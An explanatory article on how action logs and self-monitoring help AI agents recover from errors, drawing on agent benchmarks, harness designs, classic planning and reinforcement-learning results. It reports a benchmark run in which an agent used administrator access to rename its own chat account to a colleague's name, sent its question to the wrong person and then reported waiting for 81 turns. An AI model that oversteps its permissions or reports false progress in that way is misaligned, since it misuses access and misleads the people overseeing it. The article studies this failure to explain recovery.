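# Self-Monitoring and Action Logs in AI Agents' Error Recovery

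## What are an action log and self-monitoring?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions. It might run a command or open a web page, read the result, and then choose what to do next. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a system that learned from large amounts of text to generate text, and they may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. An action log is a time-ordered record of the agent's actions and their results, which the agent can read back. Self-monitoring means comparing those actions and results with the goal to detect errors or a lack of progress. Both matter because agents rarely complete long tasks without a mistake, and an agent that cannot tell what it has done has little information to help it repair one.

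*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells, from published logs, a run that contains all the parts. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone (copy) it and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned, and the account kept its false name.

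Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built the simulated company for *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 office tasks for AI agents. The company has internal websites for code, files, planning and chat, and another language model writes the coworkers' replies. The researchers list a renaming of this kind among the surprising failures, under the label "Deceiving oneself", though in their brief account the agent renames another user, not itself. The strongest model they tested finished about 30% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so the run is useful for seeing how an error develops, but not for estimating how often today's agents would make this one.

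### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such a run proceeds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

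A receipt is the result that the environment returns for an action. It may be a confirmation, the contents of a file or an error message. Codex gives each tool call an identifier and stores the output under the same identifier, so a command and its receipt stay paired however many steps follow. In the Alex Turner run, the goal was to have a repository cloned and a server running. Renaming the account was an action, and whatever the administration page displayed afterwards was its receipt. A receipt is limited evidence. For example, a confirmation that the chat accepted a message does not prove that the right person received it.

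Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop into symbols. Let $g$ be the goal and $o_0$ the first observation. At step $i$ the agent may record some reasoning $r_i$, takes an action $a_i$ and gets back an observation $o_i$. After $t$ steps the record is

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

and the next action is a draw from the agent's policy $\pi$, the rule that gives each possible action a probability:

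$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

The choice can depend only on what appears to the right of the bar. Removing a step from the record may change the probabilities, but what really happened affects the next action only if it changes the record.

### What the model reads and what the harness keeps

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so they hold no record of its earlier steps. Codex therefore resends the history with every request, and Bolin notes that each new request begins with the exact text of the previous one. (The provider can reuse its earlier computation for that shared text, which saves money but doesn't give the model any memory.) The model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action. The context has a maximum size, and when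 the history exceeds it, the harness can substitute a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a test of a compaction program. Waites set the program to run after a single message, then asked the agent whether it had been through a compaction. The agent said it had not. It described the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. Waites then added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, and the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This is only one demonstration, but there is a likely explanation for the result. The compaction had taken place in other software, between two calls to the model, so before Waites added the line, the agent could only infer the compaction from the summary.

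A model can also get information about past events from stored files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can create, read, change and delete notes that outlast a session. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's reason for such measures: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces an instruction file telling an agent that it starts each session fresh and that its files are its only memory. However, a file affects an action only once its text enters the context.

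The harness usually keeps more than it sends to the model. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon whose log only grows. The log holds the opening instructions, the messages, the tool calls with their results, and any changes to the agent's budget and permissions. The model sees only a view of this log, which the harness computes for each call by leaving out steps that a rewind has cancelled and replacing condensed messages with their summaries. The view also omits some records, such as the token counts for each turn, which are kept only for other programs to analyse. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar separation in a redesign of OpenHands, the main harness in TheAgentCompany's tests. The redesigned harness sends the model tool calls, results and error messages, but not pauses or internal state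 updates. When a summary replaces part of the history in the context, the complete log stays in storage.

For error recovery, a record counts as an action log only if the agent can access it while recovery is still possible. A record that only auditors or engineers read can explain a failure afterward, but it cannot help the agent during the run. The log can still be stored outside the agent's context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that does this and lets the model and its harness fetch parts of the log, such as the events that led up to a particular action.

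### The log, its summary, the lesson and the world

People often use "memory" to mean several different things, and the Alex Turner run helps distinguish them. The raw log contains the change of name, the message and its recipient, and then 81 reports of waiting.

A summary is a shorter text about those entries. If the harness had compacted the history halfway through the wait, the summary might well have read "asked Alex Turner for the repository location, awaiting reply." That would accurately condense what the agent had been writing, but it would be false, and it would omit the actual recipient's name, the one detail that would have exposed the mistake.

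A lesson is a general rule that the agent or someone else draws from a run for use in later tasks. "Look colleagues up in the directory before messaging them" would be a sensible lesson here. If the misdirected message had happened to get the right answer, the same log could have led to the much worse lesson that renaming an account is a way to reach someone.

The world state is what is true outside the agent. When the run ended, an account in the company's chat had the wrong name, a colleague had received a question meant for someone else, nobody had asked Alex Turner anything, and there was no repository on the disk.

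Each of these can be wrong while the others are right, and correcting one does not correct the others. A harness can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the renaming, and the agent will continue with a clean history, but the account will still have its false name, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out. L3M has the same limit, since its rewind restores local files that the agent edited but cannot recall a web request already sent. A change that an action makes outside the agent is called a side effect. Wang, Wen and colleagues count 98 agent actions in the Alex Turner run but only two side effects, the new name and the misdirected message, which are the important events in the run.

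### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing have long distinguished faults, errors and failures, and Wang, Wen and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. A fault is a candidate cause of an error. An error is a deviation in the state of the agent or its environment. A failure is a violation of the task's specification. They divide the specification into four parts: the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold along the way, the actions the agent may take, and a budget.

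In the Alex Turner run, these definitions place the fault at the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. That decision immediately led to an error in the company's user records. Another error arose when the message went to the wrong colleague, because the agent's later output took for granted that it had asked Alex. The run failed both because it produced no repository or server and because it included an action outside the agent's permissions, which would have violated the specification even if the cloning had gone perfectly. The word "candidate" is useful in the definition of a fault because another analyst could reasonably place the fault in the set-up, which gave administrator's rights to an agent that only needed to ask a question.

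An agent recovers from an error when it removes the error, or the error's effect on the task, whether or not it then completes the whole task. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that was looking up a flight on the Delta Air Lines website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar by mistake instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It identified the mistake at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8 to resume the search.

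The origin of an error is the step where it first enters a run, and the symptom is the later step where it becomes visible. In the flight search, they were a step or two apart. In the Alex Turner run, the origin was the decision to rename the account, and the symptom was the long wait. Where that symptom begins is a matter of judgement, because waiting a turn or two for a colleague is normal but waiting twenty is a sign of trouble. In the written protocol that Wang, Wen and colleagues later applied to 95 failed runs, the symptom comes later still, at the final output or the end of the run. Someone who examined only that last part would find an unanswered message and might blame the colleague for not replying.

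### Monitoring oneself with a log

Wang, Wen and colleagues report that two observations in the run showed the mistake before the end, but the agent acted on neither. A missing record is unlikely to explain this. Xu and colleagues report that the model's input at every step in their OpenHands agent includes the earlier history and the latest observation, so the agent very probably had the evidence in its context for much of the wait. It could read its log, but it did not compare what was there with what it was supposed to be doing.

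Self-monitoring adds that comparison to a log. At any point during the 81 turns, the agent could have looked up the entry for its message and checked the recipient's name against the instruction to ask Alex Turner. Counting the turns since anything had changed is a cruder check that would also have revealed a problem. To fix the problem after either check, the agent would still have had to find the real Alex and restore the account's name. Some checks don't need the log. For example, listing the files in the working folder would have shown that there was no repository, though not why.

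"Self-monitoring" is a functional term and implies nothing about consciousness or an inner observer. Duan and colleagues judge whether an agent has recognised an error entirely from the record. They count an error as recognised if the agent acknowledges it in its output or if its next actions are plainly aimed at correcting it. This makes recognition testable but leaves some cases open. In one of their examples, an agent has already established that one product is over budget and that another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. It eventually picks the right product, but no step shows whether it ever noticed that it was going in circles, so Duan and colleagues would record a recovery with no point of recognition.

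## Why would an agent need a record of what it has done?

Suppose an agent has no record, only its goal and its latest observation. In the notation above, its choice of action then depends on $\pi(\cdot \mid g, o_t)$ instead of $\pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. Researchers call this a memoryless policy. Suppose also that the same observation always produces the same action. If an action fails and the screen looks the same afterwards, the agent will repeat that action forever. This happens however good the agent is at solving problems, because nothing it can read shows that it has already tried the action.

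### What a memoryless rule can achieve

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a very small task to show how much reward an agent can lose when it cannot tell states apart. The task has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action differs between the two states.

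An agent that always takes the same action wins $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. An agent that tosses a coin breaks even on average. An agent that alternates between the actions loses at most once and then wins every time. If $R$ is 10 and the agent takes 100 steps, the fixed rule ends at −980 or worse, the coin at about 0, and alternation at 980 or better. The gap grows with $R$ without limit. To alternate, the agent only has to remember its last action, which is about the shortest log possible.

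Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, describes an agent that leaves an office to find a printer and will probably end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but call for different moves. A fixed rule such as "in a hall, go east" works in one place but fails forever in the other, so the average number of steps is infinite under any fixed rule. Kaelbling notes in *State-Free Stochastic Policies* (1996) that choosing at random eventually gets the agent out of the hall. A fairly simple calculation gives the best probabilities in this small example, but the general problem is much harder. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large problems.

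These are worst cases. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, point out that memoryless policies do fairly well in many tasks where the agent can't see everything. If the agent can see everything that matters, its latest observation is enough. They also give an example of a task that needs only one bit of memory. A cart has to drive to a loading point and back but cannot detect whether it is loaded, so along the track it cannot tell which way to go. The cart solves the problem by setting the bit at one end and clearing it at the other. The worst-case results therefore establish a need for some memory, but it may be much less than a full action log.

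### How much a log is worth

If only one of $n$ identical doors opens, an agent that picks at random each time, with no record of earlier picks, needs $n$ tries on average. An agent that logs its failures never tries a door twice, so it needs $(n+1)/2$ on average, a saving of less than half for any number of doors. With 100 doors, the log reduces the average from 100 tries to 50.5.

Now imagine ten two-way choices in a row, where any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Let $E_m$ be the average number of steps that a coin-tossing agent needs to get through $m$ choices. It first needs $E_{m-1}$ steps to get through all but the last. It then takes one more step, and half the time that step is wrong and it must begin again:

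$$E_m = E_{m-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_m, \quad\text{so}\quad E_m = 2E_{m-1} + 2 = 2^{m+1} - 2.$$

For ten choices this gives 2,046 steps. An agent with a log makes each mistake at most once. A mistake at choice $k$ adds $k$ steps, so ten mistakes add $1 + 2 + \cdots + 10 = 55$. The final run without mistakes takes another 10, for a total of at most 65 steps. On average the agent guesses wrong at half of the choices, so it needs $27.5 + 10 = 37.5$ steps, about 1/55 of what the coin-tosser needs.

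In both tasks the agent can see where it is but not which option is right, and that missing information has the same effect as the cart's invisible load. Two changes to the ten-choice task show where the large gain comes from.

| Task | Average without a record | Average with a log |
|---|---|---|
| 100 identical doors | 100 tries | 50.5 tries |
| Ten choices; an error sends the agent back to the start | 2,046 steps | 37.5 steps |
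| Ten choices; after an error the agent stays where it is | 20 steps | 15 steps |
| Ten choices; the agent learns only at the end whether all were right | 1,024 full attempts | 512.5 full attempts |

If an error doesn't erase the agent's progress, the log saves only a quarter of the steps. If the agent gets no feedback until the end, the task becomes equivalent to searching 1,024 identical doors, and the gain falls back to about twofold. The log is most valuable when errors erase earlier progress and the results show which choice was wrong.

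How much a log helps also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose the agent makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. Over ten choices, it needs about 19 steps without a log and 15.5 with one, a small difference. Over fifty choices, it needs about 1,930 steps without a log and 178 with one. A better agent can therefore do without a log on short tasks, but it still needs one on longer tasks.

In *Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) found the same pattern in experiments with simple search programs. The programs had to stack 50 blocks without knowing that stacking was the way to reach the goal. In one version, a program could take a block off the stack and put it back on the table, while in another, doing so knocked down the whole stack. One program, edge counting, always took the action it had taken least often in its current situation. Another,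 min-LRTA*, kept an estimate of each action's distance from the goal and corrected it according to where the action led.

In the unforgiving version, edge counting needed an estimated 250 billion times as many actions as min-LRTA*. In the forgiving version it needed about four times as many, and when the researchers started that version with all but four blocks already stacked, edge counting was the faster of the two. Edge counting keeps a tally of its actions but doesn't record their results. In a task where errors have serious consequences, a list of actions without their results may therefore be of very little use.

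Koenig and Simmons describe tasks in which a program can undo any single mistake in one step, but more actions lead away from the goal than towards it. Edge counting still takes exponentially long on these tasks, so an agent may need a log even when each mistake is easy to undo.

### Invisible actions and late results

Some actions change nothing that the agent can later see. In the Alex Turner run, the working folder looked the same after the misdirected message as if the agent had asked nobody. An agent that has to pay an invoice but cannot view the account has the same problem as the cart. Without a record, an agent following a fixed rule will either keep paying the invoice or never pay it.

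Results can also arrive long after the action that caused them, and the agent then needs some record of its path to work out which action to credit or blame. Singh and colleagues give an example with two starting points that lead to places that look the same. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later from one starting point but not from the other. A learning method that looks only one step ahead gives both starting points the same value, because neither brings an immediate reward and the next places look identical. A method that adds up the rewards along each whole path gives them different values.

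One of the learning methods that Peshkin and colleagues tested makes this kind of bookkeeping explicit. During a trial, the program counts how often it has taken each action $u$ in each situation $x$. When the trial ends, it adjusts its preferences in proportion to

$$N_{x,u} - \mathbb{E}[N_{x,u}],$$

the actual count minus the count that its own policy would have led one to expect. A surprising result therefore changes the program's preference for unusual actions more than for routine ones. Here the record serves training, and the program never reads it back while acting. But an agent that tries to explain a failure during a run has the same problem, and it cannot compare what it did with what it normally does if it has kept no account of either.

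### Why an agent's own choices are not evidence

A log can also mislead an agent that misreads the entries about its own choices. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. Its history now contains the entry "opened box 1", and in every recording with that entry, box 1 held the prize. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will be certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked.

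Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the model opens and $o$ what it finds inside. A model that makes this mistake updates its beliefs by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

whereas the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, something the agent brought about itself. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects," so the correct formula leaves out the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which measures how well the choice fits each possible location of the prize. The formula still contains $a$ in the last factor, because the agent can't interpret what it found without knowing which box it opened.

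The mistake can lead to endless repetition. The researchers simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran an imitator of this expert for 20 rounds at a time. In three runs, the imitator took its own pulls as evidence. It found the best arm in one run, mostly pulled a bad arm in another, and in the third pulled a bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it was mainly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

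Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. When a pull of arm 3 pays nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with arm 1, should fall to a third of what they were. The deluded imitator also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. Each failure therefore doubles the odds it gives to the arm that failed.

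Language models can make the same mistake, because the text they produce goes back into their context along with text from outside. For a coding agent, the result of the next test is evidence about whether the fault was in the configuration file, but the entry "edited the configuration file" is not. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when observations reveal most of what the agent needs to know, and serious when they are ambiguous. They propose letting the model act during training and having an expert show what they would have done at each point. They regarded learning the distinction from recordings alone as an open problem.

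The rule assumes that when the agent chose, it knew nothing about the hidden fact beyond what its history still contains. This assumption can fail in long runs. If the agent read a clue, acted on it, and then lost the clue when the harness compacted the history, its earlier choice does carry some information about the clue. But if the agent finds only the action in its log, it cannot tell whether the choice was well-founded or a guess.

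### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

A designer who knew every obstacle in advance could give the agent just the memory it needed, like the cart's single bit. Barnett and Gillen (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* that this is impossible for the most demanding work. Their paper is mainly about the danger of unintended goals. Their argument begins with what they call hard tasks, such as curing cancer, which need many steps and where very few sequences of steps succeed. People can describe the desired outcome but not how to reach it, and the obstacles are varied and unlike those the AI met in training.

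Barnett and Gillen reason from this that an AI cannot have a ready-made answer to every obstacle. Working them all out beforehand would take an enormous amount of computation, most of it for obstacles that never come up, and would still fail whenever a new kind of obstacle appeared. It is more efficient for the AI to keep track of its intended outcome and work out a strategy when it meets an obstacle. They add that the AI will have to learn facts and skills during the work, since some of them will not exist when its training ends. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations.

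This argument rests on the nature of the tasks and on historical examples, without an experiment. It gives good reason to expect that a capable agent will need access to its goal and to a description of the obstacle it faces. It also implies that the agent must store what it learns, in its context or in files if its weights stay fixed. But it does not show that the agent needs a chronological list of its actions. A well-kept set of findings might be enough, and an agent that solved every new obstacle on the first attempt would have no failures to remember.

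The case for a log also depends on two premises: first attempts at new obstacles often fail, and the failures are not visible afterwards. Both are plausible for research and programming. One reason to keep a full log rather than a few selected facts is that when an obstacle is unpredictable, so is the detail of the history that will help to overcome it. In the Alex Turner run, for instance, the important detail turned out to be the recipient of one message.

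### Alternatives to a log

The simplest alternative to keeping a record is to check the environment again. An agent that has forgotten whether it created a file can list the folder, which is often safer than relying on a record because the folder shows what exists now. But checking works only for actions that leave visible traces, and failed attempts frequently leave none. For example, a login page may look the same after ten rejected passwords as it does after no attempts.

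An agent can also make its own traces. In the nineteenth century, the French engineer Charles Pierre Trémaux devised a rule for exploring mazes this way. The walker marks both ends of a passage on every trip through it and prefers unmarked passages. If a new passage leads to a junction that already has marks, the walker turns back. The walker never enters a passage with two marks at its entrance. Following this rule, the walker can explore the whole maze if necessary without going through any passage more than twice or having to remember anything.

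Peshkin and colleagues explain that marks help because they change what the agent observes, so it can act differently even though its rule for choosing actions stays fixed. They compare this to writing a grocery list or leaving a book by the door, and note that with enough bits of external memory, a memoryless rule can perform as well as any rule with memory. A language model that reads its log works in much the same way, since its weights stay fixed while the growing text in its context changes what it does next.

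In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested the value of such marks in an organism without a brain. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell, leaves a trail of slime as it crawls. When the researchers offered it one path with old slime and one without, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean path. When both paths had slime, the moulds still moved forward and showed no preference for either path.

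The researchers then put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. The smell drew the moulds into the U, and to get out they had to move away from the sugar. Of 24 moulds on a clean surface, 96% reached the sugar within 120 hours. Another 24 started on a surface already coated with slime, which hid their own trails, and only 33% succeeded. They also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. The coating might have made it harder for the moulds to sense the sugar, so the researchers repeated the test without the barrier. Only one mould in each group then failed to arrive, so the trail made a difference only when the moulds had to escape a trap.

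The trail may not be the mould's only memory. *Physarum* also seems to store the location of food in the thickness of its tubes, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a later review. Other animals mark places they have used up. Honeybees leave a chemical on flowers they have emptied, and wolves, foxes and chipmunks urinate where they have dug up stored food, according to The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it’s been*.

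A mark of this kind contains less information than an action log. It shows that someone has been to a place, but not when, why or with what result. The coated dishes also show that marks stop working when others leave identical ones, which could easily happen when several software agents share a folder.

An agent can also restart without any history. This works well when each attempt takes little time and computation and has a good chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, if it can recognise success. But the coin-tossing agent in the ten-choice task already restarts this way, and it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. These averages also assume that the attempts are independent. If the same model is very likely to choose a particular wrong option, it may do so in attempt after attempt. Restarting also doesn't undo side effects, so the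 agent may send a second copy of a message. A clear advantage of restarting is that it removes misleading history, although it removes useful history too.

Finally, training can give an agent habits of recovery that need no record of the run. Barnett and Gillen mention a walking robot that regains its balance after a gentle poke but can't get up after a fall. The robot can handle small disturbances by responding to its present posture, without knowing what pushed it. One way to teach such habits is DAgger, a training method that Ortega and colleagues compare with their own. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner has reached, including those it reached by mistake. The learner thus gets practice in recovering from its own errors, which recordings of a faultless expert would not provide.

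Such habits are probably enough for many routine errors, such as a mistyped command that produces a clear message. They work less well when the right response depends on what the agent has already tried. Retrying when a server does not answer is sensible after the first failure but not after the fiftieth, and the agent needs at least a count of its failures to tell the difference.

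## Why must the record connect actions to goals?

A count of failures can show an agent that it should stop retrying, but not what it should do next. Suppose the log contains fifty entries that read "download sales.csv: server did not answer". If the user wanted a chart of the sales, the agent should replace the step, perhaps by finding another copy of the file. If the user wanted to know whether the server was working, the agent already has the answer. If the user no longer wants the chart, the agent should drop the download. If the server is down for an hour's maintenance and nobody is in a hurry, the agent should wait and retry. The list of actions is the same in every case, but the right response depends on what the download was for and whether anyone still needs it.

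### Shakey's triangle table

Robot engineers faced this problem early. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, had a camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A program called STRIPS planned its actions, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. Fikes (1971) introduced PLANEX in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*.

A robot's plan can fail at any step because wheels slip and people move boxes. Replanning after every action would avoid most of these problems, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) rejected this as too slow in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. Their planner, STRIPS, needed two to twelve minutes to find a plan of four to seven steps. Instead, they stored each plan in a triangle table, which shows what each action supplies to later ones.

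STRIPS describes an action by the facts that must hold before it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In a simplified example, Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the door between them is shut. To get the box into room 1, Shakey plans to open the door, go through it and push the box back. Each row of the table lists facts that hold just before a step, and each column shows where they came from. Nothing later in the plan needs the facts in brackets.

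| Just before | True at the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the door | robot in room 1 | | | |
| 2. Go through to room 2 | robot in room 1 | door open | | |
| 3. Push the box to room 1 | box in room 2 | door open | robot in room 2 | |
| Goal | | (door open) | | box in room 1, (robot in room 1) |

A column shows the purpose of an action. Here the robot opens the door so that it can go through and later push the box through.

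After each action, PLANEX looks for the latest point from which the rest of the plan will still work. The plan works from step $i$ if every fact that the remaining steps and the goal need is either true now or will come from one of those steps in time. The facts that must be true now lie in row $i$ and below, to the left of step $i$'s own column. If $m_{r,c}$ stands for the needed facts in row $r$ and column $c$, with the starting facts in column 0, they are

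$$K_i = \bigcup_{r \ge i}\ \bigcup_{c < i} m_{r,c}.$$

Fikes and colleagues call this block of the table a kernel. The example has four:

| Where the plan can resume | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the goal is met | box in room 1 |
| Step 3 | robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open |
| Step 2 | robot in room 1, box in room 2, door open |
| Step 1 | robot in room 1, box in room 2 |

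The robot could carry out step 2 without a box in room 2, but step 3 would then fail, so the box belongs in that kernel too.

PLANEX starts with the goal and works backwards until it finds a kernel whose facts are all true. If someone has already opened the door, it skips to step 2. If the wheels slip and the robot never leaves room 1, it repeats step 2, but if the door shuts before the robot leaves, it returns to step 1. If a person carries the box into room 1, PLANEX stops. If the door shuts after the robot has entered room 2, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. That plan can be short, because step 3 becomes possible again as soon as the robot opens the door from the other side. Fikes and colleagues found that a few extra actions were typically enough to rejoin the original plan.

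PLANEX can also replace part of a step, because it works with a general version of the plan in which variables stand for many of the particular rooms, doors and boxes. If a door is locked, the robot may be able to reuse the same steps with another door and go through a different room. In a hypothetical example, the robot plans to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX would continue with that box, since it serves the same purpose.

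However, the scan has the same weakness as a memoryless policy. If the wheels slip every time, the kernel for step 2 is true every time, and the scan alone would keep selecting that step. To decide when to try another way, an agent needs both the table, which shows what an action is for, and a log of how often that action has failed.

### Goals and subgoals

STRIPS plans by working backwards from the goal. It cannot show that the box is in room 1, so it looks for an action that would put it there and finds pushing. The conditions for pushing become a subgoal. To meet them, the agent must go through the door, and to do that it must first open the door. Programmers often keep such goals in a stack, a list from which the newest item is always removed first, with the overall goal at the bottom. When the agent achieves a subgoal, it removes that subgoal from the stack and returns to the goal beneath.

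When an approach fails, a stack of goals lets the agent step back, which means dropping that approach and returning to a higher-level goal to choose another. If the door will not open, the next goal down the stack is to get the robot into room 2, and another door would do. If there is no way in, the goal below that is to have the box in room 1, and the agent could ask someone to push it out. The stack also shows which work has become pointless. Once the box is in room 1, for whatever reason, the agent no longer needs to open the door.

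An agent that loses track of the goals behind a subgoal may keep pursuing the subgoal after it stops serving them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. A common example is an agent that keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. In a team of agents, an agent assigned to check answers may reject results that already satisfy the task.

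### When should an agent give up an intention?

In belief-desire-intention theory, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, an intention is a commitment that an agent does not constantly reconsider, because it has limited time to think and its other plans depend on the commitment. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this idea in 1990. In their version, an agent that adopts a goal $p$ for a reason $q$ keeps the goal until it believes that $p$ is already true, that $p$ can never become true, or that $q$ no longer holds.

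In the download example, $p$ is having the sales figures and $q$ is the user's wish for a chart. Fifty failures suggest that this server is a poor way to achieve $p$, but they don't show that $p$ is impossible, and they are irrelevant to $q$. The agent should therefore keep the goal and change the method. It can reason this way only if it has access to $p$ and $q$ as well as the failed action.

The rule doesn't specify how often to check. In the Alex Turner run, the agent wrote as if a reply could still come, so it had no reason under the rule to stop waiting. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied the timing of such checks in 1991, using simulated agents on a grid where targets appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, did better when the grid changed slowly because they wasted little time on checks, while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered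 at every step, tended to do better when it changed fast.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that such theories prescribe how an agent should revise its views, whereas their own experiments measure what language models do. The 1991 result is still a rough guide. A coding agent's folder rarely changes unless the agent changes it, so the agent can probably work for long stretches between reviews, provided a repeated failure triggers one.

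### Plan files and progress notes

Coding agents now commonly keep their goals in ordinary files so that a large job can continue across several sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness in which an "initializer" sets up the project in the first session, and each later session makes some progress and leaves written updates for the next.

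According to a page by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) on a talk by Anthropic staff, the initializer creates a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository. Git stores successive versions of the code, each with a message about the change, so its history can serve as a log of edits. Each feature has a flag that shows whether it passes its tests. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes one such list with more than 200 features, all initially set to "passes: false". The team chose JSON, a strict data format, for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

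A 2025 prompting guide from Anthropic recommends that an agent starting a new session first check which folder it is in, then read the progress notes, test list and Git history. Before starting a new feature, the agent should run a basic test of the whole program to check the record against the program's actual state. The guide's sample note lists two repairs and names the failing test to investigate next. It also includes an instruction not to remove tests, "as this could lead to missing functionality". That reason would help a later agent decide against deleting a troublesome test.

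The flags in the feature list show which goals the program has reached, much as the bottom row of a triangle table does. But the list doesn't show which features depend on which others. If the login page breaks, the agent has to work out what else to check.

In a 2026 report on building whole applications, Anthropic describes a harness that also sets goals for each stage of the work. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Before each stage, a coding agent and an evaluator agent agree in writing on what will count as done. For a program for making video games, the specification had 16 features, and the agreement for one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the running program against those criteria by clicking through it. Anthropic told the planner to describe the product and leave out detailed technical choices, because a mistake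 in those choices could spread through all the later work. Leaving them out also lets the coding agent replace a failed method without changing the goal.

These reports are better evidence of what engineers do than of how well it works. The 2025 guide recommends its files without measuring their effect. The 2026 report compares one game maker from the full harness with one from a single agent. Only the harness's game responded to the controls, but the harness cost over 20 times as much. The two runs differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much the written goals contributed.

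The need for such support also changes with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic cleared the context between sessions and passed on a written handoff. The company stopped doing this with Opus 4.5 and stopped dividing the work into stages with Opus 4.6. It kept the planner because the agent built a program with fewer features without one. By July 2026, a detailed test suite or a working mock-up could replace a simple written plan, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company also removed over 80% of its coding agent's standing instructions with no measurable loss on its coding tests, but that result doesn't show what happens without plan files.

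### How much do the records help?

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how different records affect an agent that takes over unfinished work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks. A successor then continued with the same files and the original task description. Some successors received nothing else, while others also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. The structured notes had fixed fields such as changed files, test results, remaining doubts and edits that might need undoing. The table gives the median number of events (actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

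| Successor model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
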